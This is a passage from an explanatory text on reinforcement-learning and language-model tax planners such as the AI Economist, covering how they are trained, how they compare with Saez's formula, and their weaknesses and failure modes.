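Revenue is highest at a tax rate of about 71 per cent. But if the planner learns much faster than the worker, the worker's labour barely changes while the planner compares rates, so higher rates seem to raise more revenue and the planner goes to 100 per cent. The worker then learns to stop working. If the worker is slow to start again, revenue stays at zero whatever rate the planner tries, and the planner can't learn which rates are better.

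The planner needs the total effect of a change in its rules, which has two parts:

dW/dτ = (effect at unchanged behaviour) + (effect of the change in behaviour)

At a tax rate of 80 per cent, raising the rate by one percentage point would bring in 1.7 more coins if the worker's hours stayed the same. But the worker cuts their hours, which loses 2.7 coins, so revenue falls by about 1 coin. A planner that doesn't account for the cut in hours raises the rate when it should lower it.

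Whenever the planner changes taxes, the agents' rewards change too, so behaviour that used to be best may no longer be, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out in 2020. The planner and the agents also try random actions in order to learn. When an agent's income falls, its learning algorithm can't easily distinguish a bad choice by the agent from a high tax rate the planner was trying out.

### The AI Economist's training procedure

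Before the planner starts to optimise, Zheng and colleagues train the agents to respond to taxes. The agents' network takes the current tax rates as an input. After training under many tax schedules, it can adjust the agents' behaviour as soon as the rates change, without retraining. The planner's score therefore already includes much of the agents' response.

All the agents share one network, so each learns from the experience of the others. They still behave differently because the network receives each agent's own skill, location and belongings. The planner has a separate network. Both networks learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

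In phase one there are no taxes, and labour costs start low and gradually rise. If labour costs were at their full level from the start, an untrained agent that wandered around for 100 steps would lose 21 units of utility. Its first house, at the lowest skill level, would add only about 7.6 units, before subtracting the labour cost of building it, so many agents would learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues give the length of this phase as 50 million steps in their text but 25 million in their list of settings.

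Phase two introduces taxes and lasts a billion steps. The highest permitted rate starts at 10 per cent and rises over 27 million steps, because very high taxes early on would leave the agents with no reason to keep learning. Rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so the initial cap allows only three rates in each of the seven brackets, or 2,187 possible schedules.

The planner also starts out close to random. Its training objective includes a bonus for entropy, the average of −log(probability) over its choices. Entropy is zero if the planner always picks the same rate, and 3.09 if it picks each of its 22 options for a bracket (21 rates and "no change") equally often. The bonus is large at first, so the agents face many different schedules, and it shrinks over 50 million steps. The planner and the agents then adapt to each other for the rest of the phase.

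In outline:

```
PHASE ONE: no taxes
repeat
    run the economy and update the shared agent network
    move labour costs closer to their full level

PHASE TWO: taxes, 1 billion steps
repeat
    run 30 copies of the economy for 200 steps each:
        start of each 100-step year: planner picks 7 rates, up to the cap
        every step: agents observe the rates and act
        end of each year: collect taxes and refund them equally
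    update the agent network 40 times
    update the planner network 4 times
    raise the cap; reduce the planner's entropy bonus
```

The agents get ten times as many updates as the planner, and their learning rate is three times as high (0.0003 against 0.0001). This keeps them closer to their best response as the planner's policy changes. The planner also has much less to learn from, because it sets taxes in only 60 of the 6,000 steps of planner data that each round produces. According to Rawat, the Gather-Trade-Build runs took several thousand hours of graphics-processor time.

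A larger simulated economy provides some evidence that staged training matters. Rawat describes a 2022 model by Curry and colleagues with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government. Nothing resembling a working economy emerged when all of them learned independently from the start, but one did emerge when the researchers introduced learning for consumers, firms and the government in stages.

### A test with a known answer

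Zheng and colleagues first checked their method in the one-step economy, where Saez's formula gives the optimal taxes. Wages there range from 1.24 to 159.1 coins an hour, and the planner sets its rates once, before the agents choose their hours.

Across five random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's chance events), the learned schedule was very close to the one from Saez's formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. An untaxed economy and a schedule modelled on US federal taxes both did much worse.

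This is good evidence that the training can find the right taxes when agents respond in a simple way. The benchmark wasn't entirely independent, though, because both schedules were chosen for high welfare in the simulation. Saez's formula needs an elasticity, and Zheng and colleagues used the value that produced the most welfare. The agreement is still informative because only one number in the formula could vary, while the planner could choose any combination of seven rates.

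The test leaves out most of what makes Gather-Trade-Build hard. The agents don't trade, so the best number of hours for one agent to work doesn't depend on what the others do. They can't shift income between years, and the planner never has to wait for the effects of a tax. Success here doesn't show that the same procedure finds the best taxes in the larger economy, where nobody knows the optimum. Nor does it show whether real people would respond like the agents, or whether inverse-income weights are the right ones.

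### Other ways to find the agents' response

Researchers have tried several alternatives to staged joint training:

| Approach | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Train fresh agents for every rule | A training run for each rule | Training finds the response that would occur in practice |
| Differentiate through the agents' learning | Heavy computation at each planner update | The planner knows how the agents learn |
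| Alternate between leader and followers | Many rounds of training | Followers get close to their best response in each round |
| Let a language model propose rules | Model queries, plus a training run for each rule | The model's general knowledge fits the economy |
| Learn a model of the agents | Data and training for the model | Its predictions still hold under new rules |

The most direct approach is to train new agents for each rule. The planner sets a rule, the agents train until their behaviour settles, and the planner records the result. Since the agents start from the same point each time, their response doesn't depend on which rules came before. Training agents in advance on a range of rules, and returning them to that state before each trial, can reduce the computation required.

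*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to compare several planners. The language-model planner, whose own weights stay fixed, receives a description of the problem and the rules tried so far with their results, then proposes the next rule.

They tested it in three games. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster when other apples are left nearby, and the planner sets three tax rates that depend on how much an agent has picked recently. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and the planner rewards agents for picking, cleaning and other actions. In the escape room, two of five agents must each give up a point to pull a lever so that the other three can each earn 10 points at a door, for a maximum total of 28 points per step.

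The table shows roughly how many rules each planner tried before settling, and its final score. The number of rules is the reported number of simulation steps divided by the number needed to score one rule.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 rules, 46.4 | 30 rules, 35.6 | 6 rules, 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17 rules, 44.4 | 30 rules, 39.2 | 7 rules, 24.4 |
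| AI Economist | 984 rules, 44.7 | 822 rules, 43.9 | 1,010 rules, 23.5 |
| Simple trial and error | 587 rules, 44.0 | 668 rules, 38.2 | 968 rules, 24.0 |
| MetaGrad | Never settled, 16.5 | Never settled, 16.4 | Never settled, 2.5 |

The language models needed far fewer trials, which matters when agents must be retrained for each one. But in Clean Up the AI Economist scored clearly higher, settling on a payment of about 2.75 for cleaning, while Gemini stopped at about 2.0. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the language models avoided extreme values and tended to make small changes to earlier proposals. The models also did worse without a description of the game, so much of their advantage came from prior knowledge. Harvest and Clean Up are established test games that may have appeared in the models' training data, so an unfamiliar economy would be a harder test.

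The simple trial-and-error planner, which usually repeats the best rule so far and sometimes tries a random one, matched the AI Economist in two of the three games with similar or fewer trials. Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced all of the AI Economist planner's observations in Gather-Trade-Build with constants, and its performance did not change. This suggests that a fixed tax schedule is enough in that game, and that using a network to adjust rates to market conditions makes the search harder for no benefit. The comparison used only three seeds, so it could have missed a small effect.

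### Calculating the response

MetaGrad, a 2022 method by Yang and colleagues, chooses incentives by calculating their effect on the agents' next learning step, as Baumann and colleagues' planner did. This requires access to the agents' learning process. The method also accounts for only a short span of future learning, because tracking many updates takes a lot of memory and the signal weakens. Gasztowtt and colleagues could give MetaGrad only one round of agent learning per rule, so it scored poorly partly because its task was harder.

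If the agents have already reached their best response, the planner can skip the learning steps. A worker's best hours h are those at which one more hour adds nothing to utility. This must still be true after a small change in the tax rate t, which gives

dh/dt = −(∂²u/∂h∂t)/(∂²u/∂h²)

For the worker who earns 10 coins an hour and pays 50 per cent tax, the top term is −10 and the bottom term is −0.518, so hours fall by 0.19 for each percentage point added to the tax. This takes one division because the worker makes only one choice. If the agent is a neural network with 100,000 weights, the bottom term becomes a matrix with ten billion entries, which the planner would have to invert for each update.

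*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids the inversion with a method that uses only ordinary gradients. The method allows for agents with more than one best response and is proven to converge for two kinds of policy. The proof guarantees a stationary point, where no small change to the rules improves the result to first order, but a very different set of rules could still be better. The method has been shown to work in a small grid world, which is much simpler than a tax system.

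The planner in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) doesn't need to know the agents' private information. But the paper assumes that the social cost has a single minimum and that the planner can give each agent its own incentive, which a tax planner restricted to one anonymous schedule can't do.

### Leaders, followers and learned models

A Stackelberg method can also alternate between training the followers and training the government. In a 2025 method by Mi and colleagues, which Rawat describes, the followers learn to respond to a fixed government policy, and then the government improves its policy while theirs stays fixed. Each follower reacts to a summary of the population instead of to every other follower separately. With 1,000 followers, this replaces about a million pairwise interactions with about a thousand.

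In the TaxAI simulation, GDP per person under the learned policy was four times as high as under Saez's formula and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US federal income tax. No one would expect a tax reform to multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so the figures probably reflect how badly the simulated economy performs under the other two schedules. A more useful result is that the followers had less and less to gain from changing their behaviour as training went on, as one would expect if the method was approaching an equilibrium.

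*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added competition between governments. Each government keeps its policy fixed for several steps while households respond. Training starts with no capital movement between countries and gradually allows it, so governments learn to handle their own households before they compete with each other.

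With two governments, GDP was 4.1 per cent higher under the new method than when everyone learned separately with PPO. The Gini coefficients for income and wealth were about 5 per cent lower, but household consumption was also 4.8 per cent lower. With five governments, the new method had the lowest inequality and highest consumption of the four methods tested but the lowest GDP, so whether it was an improvement depends on the welfare function.

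Theory provides only limited assurance that such methods converge. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) reports that earlier convergence results applied only near a solution or needed strong assumptions, such as followers that ignore the future. The paper proves convergence in finite time under a weaker condition, but only for Q-value iteration, not the PPO-trained networks used in most tax simulations.

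If data from the economy are expensive, the planner can practise on a learned model of the agents instead. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, call their version SWM-AP. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the economy under the current planner and record what happens.
2. Infer each agent's hidden traits, such as skill, from complete runs, and train a model that uses them to predict what happens next.
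3. Train a second network to guess the traits from the part of a run seen so far.
4. Generate imaginary runs with the model.
5. Train the planner on the real and imaginary runs together.

In a tax test with four agents in Gather-Trade-Build, SWM-AP achieved about the same productivity as a PPO planner, with more equality. Another method, whose model didn't infer traits, also raised equality, but productivity dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues report these results in charts, without percentage gains. Their theory assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a rule in the same way, but the agents in the tax test were still learning, so the model had to track changing behaviour. The model may also be least accurate for taxes unlike those in its training data, which are the ones a planner most needs to explore.

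More recent work combines language models with economic simulators. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, train a language model inside six standard macroeconomic models and reward it for what its policies do, not for how sensible they sound. A policy may take several quarters to have an effect, so it is hard to tell which decision led to the reward. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model that could test tax policies on a learned model of the economy scored about 6 per cent higher than one that chose them directly, both with and without a simulated epidemic. When its goal was GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and people worked more.

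### Recognising a failed run

The clearest sign of failure is that agents stop acting. In Clean Up, MetaGrad began by rewarding agents with about 1.5 points for doing anything other than picking or cleaning. It usually lowered this reward too slowly, and the agents stopped acting. After that, changes in the incentives had almost no effect on behaviour, so the planner received no useful signal and its incentives fluctuated slightly. A welfare score that stays flat while the planner's rules change is therefore a reason to check the agents' behaviour.

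A planner can also get stuck at the edge of its permitted range. In the escape room, MetaGrad raised the payments for both the lever and the door to their maximum. In some Harvest runs, it raised the lowest tax rate so far that agents stopped picking apples. The best rule may lie at the limit, so a designer can check an extreme value by training fresh agents under slightly less extreme rules. If welfare rises, the planner's rule was not the best one.

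Noisy estimates can make training unstable even without a learned planner. Zheng and colleagues tried to apply Saez's formula in Gather-Trade-Build with a separate elasticity for each income level. Incomes varied so much that the estimates were noisy and training became unstable, so they used a single elasticity for everyone instead.

Other failures show up only when researchers repeat the training. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained governments in TaxAI with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. Training appeared to settle into a few distinct tax regimes, depending on the seed. When the government's objective combined GDP and equality, two runs with the same seed, one with the option and one without, typically differed in GDP by only about 6 per cent of the variation between seeds. Someone who ran each version once,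 using different seeds, could easily have mistaken the effect of the seed for the effect of the policy.

Sharma recommends running both policies with the same seeds and comparing the results in pairs. The basic income lowered the wealth Gini coefficient by 0.039 on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. It would take about twenty times as many independent runs to get an equally narrow interval. Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but a government still wouldn't know which of the regimes its own economy would end up in.

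Even with perfect training, the agents can settle on different outcomes. In the public goods game where the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, suppose the planner pays out exactly half of the fund in proportion to contributions and half in equal shares. Each contributed coin then returns exactly one coin to its giver, so keeping everything and giving everything are both equilibria. The group ends with 16 coins in the first and 25.6 in the second. A planner trained only with generous players will overestimate how well this rule works. Paying slightly more than half in proportion to contributions, as in the earlier example, would rule out the worse equilibrium.

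Other equilibria are harder to spot in more complex economies. Curry and colleagues found several quite different ones when they added an export market to their model. To look for them, a designer can keep the learned taxes fixed and train several new populations of agents from different starting points. If welfare differs between populations, the designer can then continue training one agent in each while the others stay fixed. If any of these agents improves a lot, training had not finished. If none does, the taxes probably allow more than one equilibrium, although the extra training may have missed a better policy.

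## What learned tax planners have achieved

Zheng and colleagues could compare their planner's taxes with a known optimum in the one-step economy. Nobody knows the best taxes for Gather-Trade-Build, so they compared the planner with three other tax systems and trained agents to respond to each. The first has no taxes. The second uses the 2018 federal rates for a single US taxpayer, with one coin worth $1,000. It takes 10 per cent of the first 9.7 coins earned in a year and 37 per cent of anything above 510, so an agent that earns 100 coins pays about 18. The third applies Saez's formula to the incomes that agents have recently reported, again with the elasticity that gave the most welfare.

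### Gains over the Saez tax

The researchers built six versions of the world. In two of them, one with four agents and one with ten, agents can walk between four quadrants that hold different materials. In the other four, each with ten agents, water cuts the map in half. One half has wood and stone, and the other has only stone. These four versions differ in which agents start on the richer side. The learned taxes scored highest in all six versions under both of the planner's objectives. Every lead was statistically significant except one, over the US-style tax in one of the divided worlds.

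In the open worlds, the planner beat the Saez tax by these margins:

| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted by inverse income | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The second row is easier to interpret because its score is in coins, whereas a percentage gain in utility depends on where the utility scale starts. If two taxes score 100 and 108, the second is 8 per cent better. Subtracting 50 from every agent's utility changes no one's choices, but it makes the scores 50 and 58, so the gain becomes 16 per cent.

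The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat the US-style tax on weighted utility, while the US-style tax often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. Two governments could therefore agree on how the agents behave and still choose different taxes. In the 2020 version of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two was about 31 per cent higher.

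### What the planner taxed

In the open world with four agents, the three less skilled agents learned to gather wood and stone and sell them, and the most skilled agent learned to buy materials and build. Nobody programmed these roles. A skilled agent earns more from the same materials, so it can afford to buy them from the others. Without taxes, the builder worked the most and still ended with the highest utility.

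The learned tax rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent in the middle range and 20 per cent elsewhere. A builder that earns 300 coins pays 108, or 36 per cent of its income, but keeps 80 per cent of the next coin. The planner can therefore collect a lot from the builder without giving it much reason to stop building or buying materials from the others. The results fit this explanation. Under the learned rates, the most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the rest than under the other tax systems, and the low-skilled agents earned 9 per cent more from trade.

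A schedule of this shape also rewards agents that shift income between years. At the rates in the example, an agent that earns 39 coins in one year and 261 in the next pays 108 in tax over the two years, compared with 149 if it earns 150 each year. High earners in the simulation did this, which probably helps explain why yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64 per cent more common under the learned taxes. The learned taxes lost revenue to this strategy but still collected more than any of the other taxes.

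The tax schedules varied from world to world. In a divided world, the planner maximizing equality times productivity taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at a lower rate than income below 84 coins if the two most skilled agents started on the richer side, and at a higher rate if they didn't. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain these schedules intuitively.

Repeated runs in the same world, with the same objective, produced similar taxes. The researchers measured the distance between two tax schedules as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their rates. The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. Spread evenly over seven brackets, those distances would be about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. The seed therefore mattered less here than in Sharma's TaxAI experiments, where training settled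 into several distinct regimes. The schedules may still not be the best ones, because training can settle on the same inferior schedule every time.

### Taxing the buyer, hurting the sellers

The Saez tax did best with an elasticity that looks far too high. Economists would normally estimate the elasticity from data, so Zheng and colleagues did this as a comparison. They trained agents under flat taxes at various rates τ, recorded the agents' total income Z, and fitted the line

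log Z = e × log(1 − τ) + constant

In the open world with four agents, this gave an elasticity e of about 0.87, which implies that raising a flat tax from 20 to 40 per cent would reduce total income by 22 per cent. Yet the Saez tax produced its highest welfare, under both objectives, when it used an elasticity of about 3, which would imply a fall of 58 per cent. With the American value of a = 1.5 and no weight on the top earner's coins, Saez's formula gives a top rate of 43 per cent for the lower elasticity and 18 per cent for the higher one.

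The researchers trace much of the mismatch to trade. Suppose the builder gets 30 coins per house and buys 20 units of material at 5 coins each, enough for ten houses. It makes 300 coins, pays 100 to the gatherers and has an income of 200. Now a higher tax on the builder's income leads it to build only eight houses, and the weaker demand lowers the price of materials to 4 coins. The incomes change as follows:

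| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 200 | 176 | −12% |
| Gatherers together | 100 | 64 | −36% |
| Total | 300 | 240 | −20% |

Saez's formula accounts for the fall in the builder's income but assumes that the gatherers' incomes stay the same, because their tax rates haven't changed. In the simulation, the incomes of the two least skilled agents fell as the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. The builder bought less, and the price of materials and the volume of trade fell.

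A regression on total income can't reveal this either. Building creates coins while trade only moves them, so the total doesn't show that the gatherers bore most of the loss. Exaggerating the elasticity lowers the tax on the builder and so protects the gatherers, but for the wrong reason. The figure of 3 is the correction the formula needed in this world, not a measure of how strongly agents respond to taxes.

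Trade may not account for the whole gap. For both objectives, the researchers used welfare weights in the formula that were inversely proportional to income, and these weights match neither objective. Under the first objective, the weight on a coin falls faster as income rises, and under the second, the richest agent's coins have no weight. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged both differences in 2020. Tuning the elasticity may partly compensate for the wrong weights, but some of the planner's lead could still come from training on the right objective. Nobody has tested a Saez tax with matching weights in this world.

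The planner's lead over the Saez tax also seems to have depended on how the Saez tax's elasticity was set. In the 2020 version, which used an elasticity from a regression, the planner led by 16 per cent on equality times productivity. In the later version, which used a tuned elasticity, it led by 12 per cent. The two versions differ in other ways too, so tuning may not explain all of the change.

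### How much the comparison can support

Saez derived the formula for a large population whose members each respond to their own taxes, so a small trading economy is a hard test for it. Another natural comparison would be with the best fixed tax schedule that a simple search could find in the same economy. That schedule might match the learned planner, because Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the planner did equally well without its observations.

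The planner's advantage may also depend on the number of agents. When one of four agents buys most of the materials, a tax on that agent can disrupt the whole market. With ten agents, the planner's lead over the Saez tax on weighted utility fell from 8 to 2 per cent. The map was larger too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, and two population sizes are too few to show a trend. A tax on top incomes could still affect sellers in a large economy, because it reaches all the big buyers at once, but the size of that effect is unknown.

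The researchers also invented the agents' skills, drawing them from a capped Pareto distribution. They then adjusted skills and labour costs until trained agents had an income distribution roughly like that of the United States in 2018. Many combinations of skills and labour costs could produce the same income distribution but different responses to a tax. The agents' estimated elasticity, 0.87, is more than three times the mid-range value of 0.25 that Diamond and Saez use for American top earners. High taxes may therefore do more damage in the simulation than they would in the United States.

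During training, the planner raised rates on the first 9 coins of income and on income from 39 to 84 coins, which would be the middle of the American distribution. The higher rate on the first 9 coins matters little when all four agents earn more than that, because each pays the same amount on that bracket and gets the same amount back. An agent that earns less gets back more than it pays on that bracket. The same rate would look harsh in a real tax code. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build never need food or rent, so having no coins for a while does them no special harm. But a country has many people who earn little or work part time, and a high rate on their first earnings could keep some of them out of work.

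Zheng and colleagues say their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is true inside the simulation, where agents learn new behaviour for each tax. But to predict what real people would do, researchers must estimate their skills, their opportunities and how much they dislike work, mostly from what people did under past policies. Suppose many people in the data worked long hours because the pension rules rewarded it. A researcher whose model left out pensions would conclude that they don't mind long hours, and would mispredict their response to a tax once the pension rules changed. Learning agents help only if the estimated quantities are more stable than the behaviour itself. Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have estimated these quantities, and they warn against applying their conclusions to the real world.

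### Trying the taxes on people

The 2020 version included a test with human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group was meant to play four five-minute games, one under each tax system, in random order. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game, which gave them a reason to take the taxes seriously. They earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

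The researchers used one fixed schedule from the earlier simulations, so the planner didn't adapt to these players. They named the schedule "Camelback" after its shape, with high rates between 39 and 160 coins. People earned less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided all the bracket limits by three. They also made moving and gathering free of effort and removed trade, because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use.

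The Camelback schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and its lead was statistically significant only over no tax. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on utility weighted by inverse income. The first result comes from 51 usable games, and the second from a separate batch of 60 usable games.

Taxes learned from simulated agents worked at all with people, which is encouraging because the people behaved quite differently. Some players used houses to block others from the materials or trap them in corners, which the trained agents hadn't learned to do. But the test had no trade, so it provided no evidence on the main explanation for the planner's advantage over the Saez tax, which is that the planner protects the income of those who sell to the rich.

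The researchers also left out 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins. They wanted to remove games that had gone wrong, for instance through lost connections, but a tax that discourages work also lowers production. The rule could therefore have removed some of the games in which a tax did the most harm. A rule based on connection records or player activity would have avoided this risk.

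### Weighing deaths against output

A team from Salesforce and Harvard applied the same approach to Covid-19 in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. The agents are the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. Each sets how strict its restrictions are on a scale from 1 to 10 and can change them at most once every 28 days. The planner is the federal government, which decides every 90 days how much to pay each person, from nothing to about $55 a day. Payments reduce the harm that restrictions do to a state's economy, so the federal government can use them to encourage stricter policies.

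Both levels of government maximise a score of the form

F = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health index that falls with each death, and E is an economic index that rises with output, more steeply when output is low. The team scaled both so that staying fully open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing as much as possible gives H = 1 and E = 0. The weight α determines how much economic loss a government will accept to prevent deaths.

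The team inferred α from governments' actual policies, treating those policies as optimal. It assumed that each state's best achievable combinations of H and E lie on a curve E = (1 − H)^x, and that the state's policies had put it on that curve. For example, if a state had H = 0.75 and E = 0.5, x must be 0.5. At that point, a small increase in H lowers E by the same amount, so the point is optimal only for a government that values the two equally, and α must be 0.5. If the same increase lowered E by twice as much, α would be two thirds.

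With these weights, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent compared with the real policies in the same simulation. States imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner. Unemployment was higher on average, and considerably fewer people died. Welfare rose in 33 of the 51 states and districts. It did not rise in the others, partly because the learned federal policy paid out only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. These payments raise a state's score, while the federal government bears the cost.

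If better policies were available, as the simulation suggests, the governments' choices are a less reliable guide to what they valued, and so are the weights inferred from those choices. The same problem would arise for a tax planner trained on weights inferred from existing taxes. The team presents the inferred weights as a way to compare policies and recommends that anyone using such a system settle the priorities first.

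The weights strongly affect the outcome. Quadrupling the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, α/(1 − α), raised average payments from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

The team also fitted the simulation to data from all of 2020, so the learned policies, which start in March 2020, benefit from hindsight that real governments didn't have. In the model, infections never cross state lines and everyone within a state is affected alike, so the score doesn't account for some groups losing more jobs or more lives than others. The Lucas critique applies here in its original form because, although the states learn, the model uses fixed curves fitted to past behaviour to predict how restrictions affect infection and unemployment. People who are tired of restrictions may respond differently.

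### A planner that learns from its prompt

Karten and colleagues replaced the neural networks of the AI Economist with language models. The same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, plays the planner and all 100 workers, each with its own biography. Its weights stay fixed during the simulation. The planner's prompt contains the spread of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax rates so far. In response, the planner can change each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The prompt first encourages it to try varied rates and later to settle on the best. Welfare dropped from 85 per cent of the best value to 63 per cent without the advice to settle, and to 78 per cent without the advice to explore.

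The planner also needs to leave each schedule in place long enough for workers to adjust:

| Steps in a tax year | Steps in total | Welfare, as a share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a new schedule took effect, which fits the levelling-off at 128. Runs with shorter tax years were also shorter overall, but the planner could still revise its taxes more than 30 times in each, so a lack of attempts is unlikely to explain the poor results. A stronger model, GPT-4o, also helped, bringing welfare to 98 per cent of the best value.

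In the main comparison, the researchers used the seven American tax brackets and workers who lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent relative to the 2024 federal rates, while a schedule the researchers label "Saez" raised it by 114 per cent. In a second comparison, with three brackets and no dissatisfaction penalty, the Saez schedule again produced higher welfare than the planner's.

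These results contradict the abstract, in which Karten and colleagues write that their planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions. In the introduction they claim only that welfare is similar, which is closer to what they found. In the seven-bracket case, the solution labelled "Saez" didn't come from Saez's formula. The researchers started from the planner's own schedule, tried nearby tax rates and kept the best. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how language models perform against economic theory, but it does show that the planner had stopped early, since searching nearby rates raised welfare by about a tenth. Starting a search from the federal rates would test the researchers' argument that Saez's method needs the planner's solution as a starting point.

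The design of the penalty could account for much of the 93 per cent gain. The penalty can halve a worker's utility, so a schedule that satisfied every dissatisfied worker and changed nothing else could double those workers' utility. Much of the gain may therefore depend on which workers the language model classifies as satisfied.

Another weakness of the welfare function is that its inverse-income weights, like those in the first AI Economist paper, aren't scaled to sum to one, so a worker who earns less can add more to the score. A planner could exploit this by discouraging work. The researchers report that the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale here, but a planner with more training might learn to do it.

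### Elected planners

In another version of the simulation, workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep or replace the planner. Candidates publish their reasoning and their proposed taxes. One promised a rate of 18 per cent on income from $47,000 to $160,000, paid for by a small tax increase on income above $1 million. The candidate had reasoned that founders would support this and teachers wouldn't object.

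With three workers, two kept electing each other and each had a utility of about 8,000, while the third was about 25 per cent worse off. Two votes always win, so the third worker has no protection against the tyranny of the majority that Koster and colleagues warned about.

With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a planner with unusually good taxes took office and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things. The peaks in welfare suggest that changing planners helps the search for good taxes. But average welfare over many terms matters more to the workers than the best year, and a government could get the same benefit by testing candidates' taxes in a simulation before adopting them.

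### Simulators with other goals

Other simulated governments have different goals, under which the same taxes would rank differently. Some trained in TaxAI maximise GDP, which measures total output but not the leisure people lose or who receives the income. Others combine GDP with equality. A planner that quadruples GDP in TaxAI hasn't necessarily done better than one that raises weighted utility by 8 per cent in Gather-Trade-Build, because the first might have done so by making everyone work longer hours. To compare two planners, a researcher has to run them in the same economy and score both on each objective.

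How tax revenue is used can also differ. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) extends Gather-Trade-Build to four materials and lets taxes pay for growing or extracting more of them. Six agents operate under one of three systems. In the most libertarian, each agent decides which materials its own taxes pay for. In the middle one, the agents rank the materials and the planner follows the combined ranking. In the most collective, the planner chooses the materials.

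Agents in this world can also build houses together for a larger reward, but only once they use the same letters for the same materials. They developed a shared vocabulary most readily when the planner controlled the spending, and societies with a more closely shared vocabulary were also more equal. In earlier experiments with the same three systems, Dizaji had found more prosperity and less equality at the libertarian end. Dizaji stresses that the new results are tentative, and the correlation between shared vocabulary and equality doesn't show which caused the other. The results suggest that two governments with identical taxes can produce different societies if different people decide how to spend the money, which a comparison of tax rates would miss.

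## Checking a planner before relying on it

A high score in training shows that a planner did well on one formula with one population of agents. Before anyone relies on the planner, a designer can test how much that success depends on the formula, the agents or the training itself. The test that takes the least work needs only results the designer already has.

### Scoring the outcome again

The designer scores the planner's chosen outcome under welfare functions the planner wasn't trained on. The loss under each function is the percentage by which the outcome's score falls short of the best known score. The table gives the losses for the earlier distributions A = (10, 20, 30, 140), B = (30, 35, 40, 45) and C = (25, 40, 55, 60), with 0% marking the distribution that each function ranks first.

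| Loss under | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Equality × productivity | 52% | 5% | 0% |
| Nash product (fourth root) | 29% | 13% | 0% |
| Maximin | 67% | 0% | 17% |

Someone who cares about equality times productivity would lose about half of what they value if the planner maximised the sum. Choosing B for the sake of the poorest person gives up a quarter of total income. C loses at most 17 per cent under any of the four functions, so it looks safe for a designer who can't decide among them. But choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss is also a value judgement, because it treats all four functions equally, including any that the designer finds implausible.

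The percentages also depend on how the score is written. The fourth root of the Nash product is in coins per person, and on that measure B's loss is 5.5 coins per person, or 13 per cent. Using the product itself gives the same ranking of distributions but a loss of 43 per cent for B. Reporting losses in coins per person is therefore safer wherever the function allows it.

In a larger simulation nobody knows the best outcome for each function, so the designer has to train a planner on each and compare the results. The comparison requires a record of every agent's coins and labour. The language-model planner in *Economic World Model* had GDP as its only objective, and the published charts for those runs track GDP, income after tax, hours worked and consumption. People worked more hours, so GDP overstates the gain. In runs with a simulated epidemic, the planner limited the fall in GDP to 10.4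 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for a model that set taxes without simulating them first. The charts do not show which households bore the fall, so they are not enough to score the policy under maximin.

Sometimes the same allocation scores well under rival welfare functions. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) trains a network to divide indivisible items so that any envy one person has of another would disappear if one item were removed from the other's bundle. Its allocations reach about 97 per cent of the best possible Nash welfare and 96 per cent of the best possible total utility, so supporters of either function give up little. Letting people take turns picking items reaches 94 and 92 per cent.

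### Simple rules as rivals

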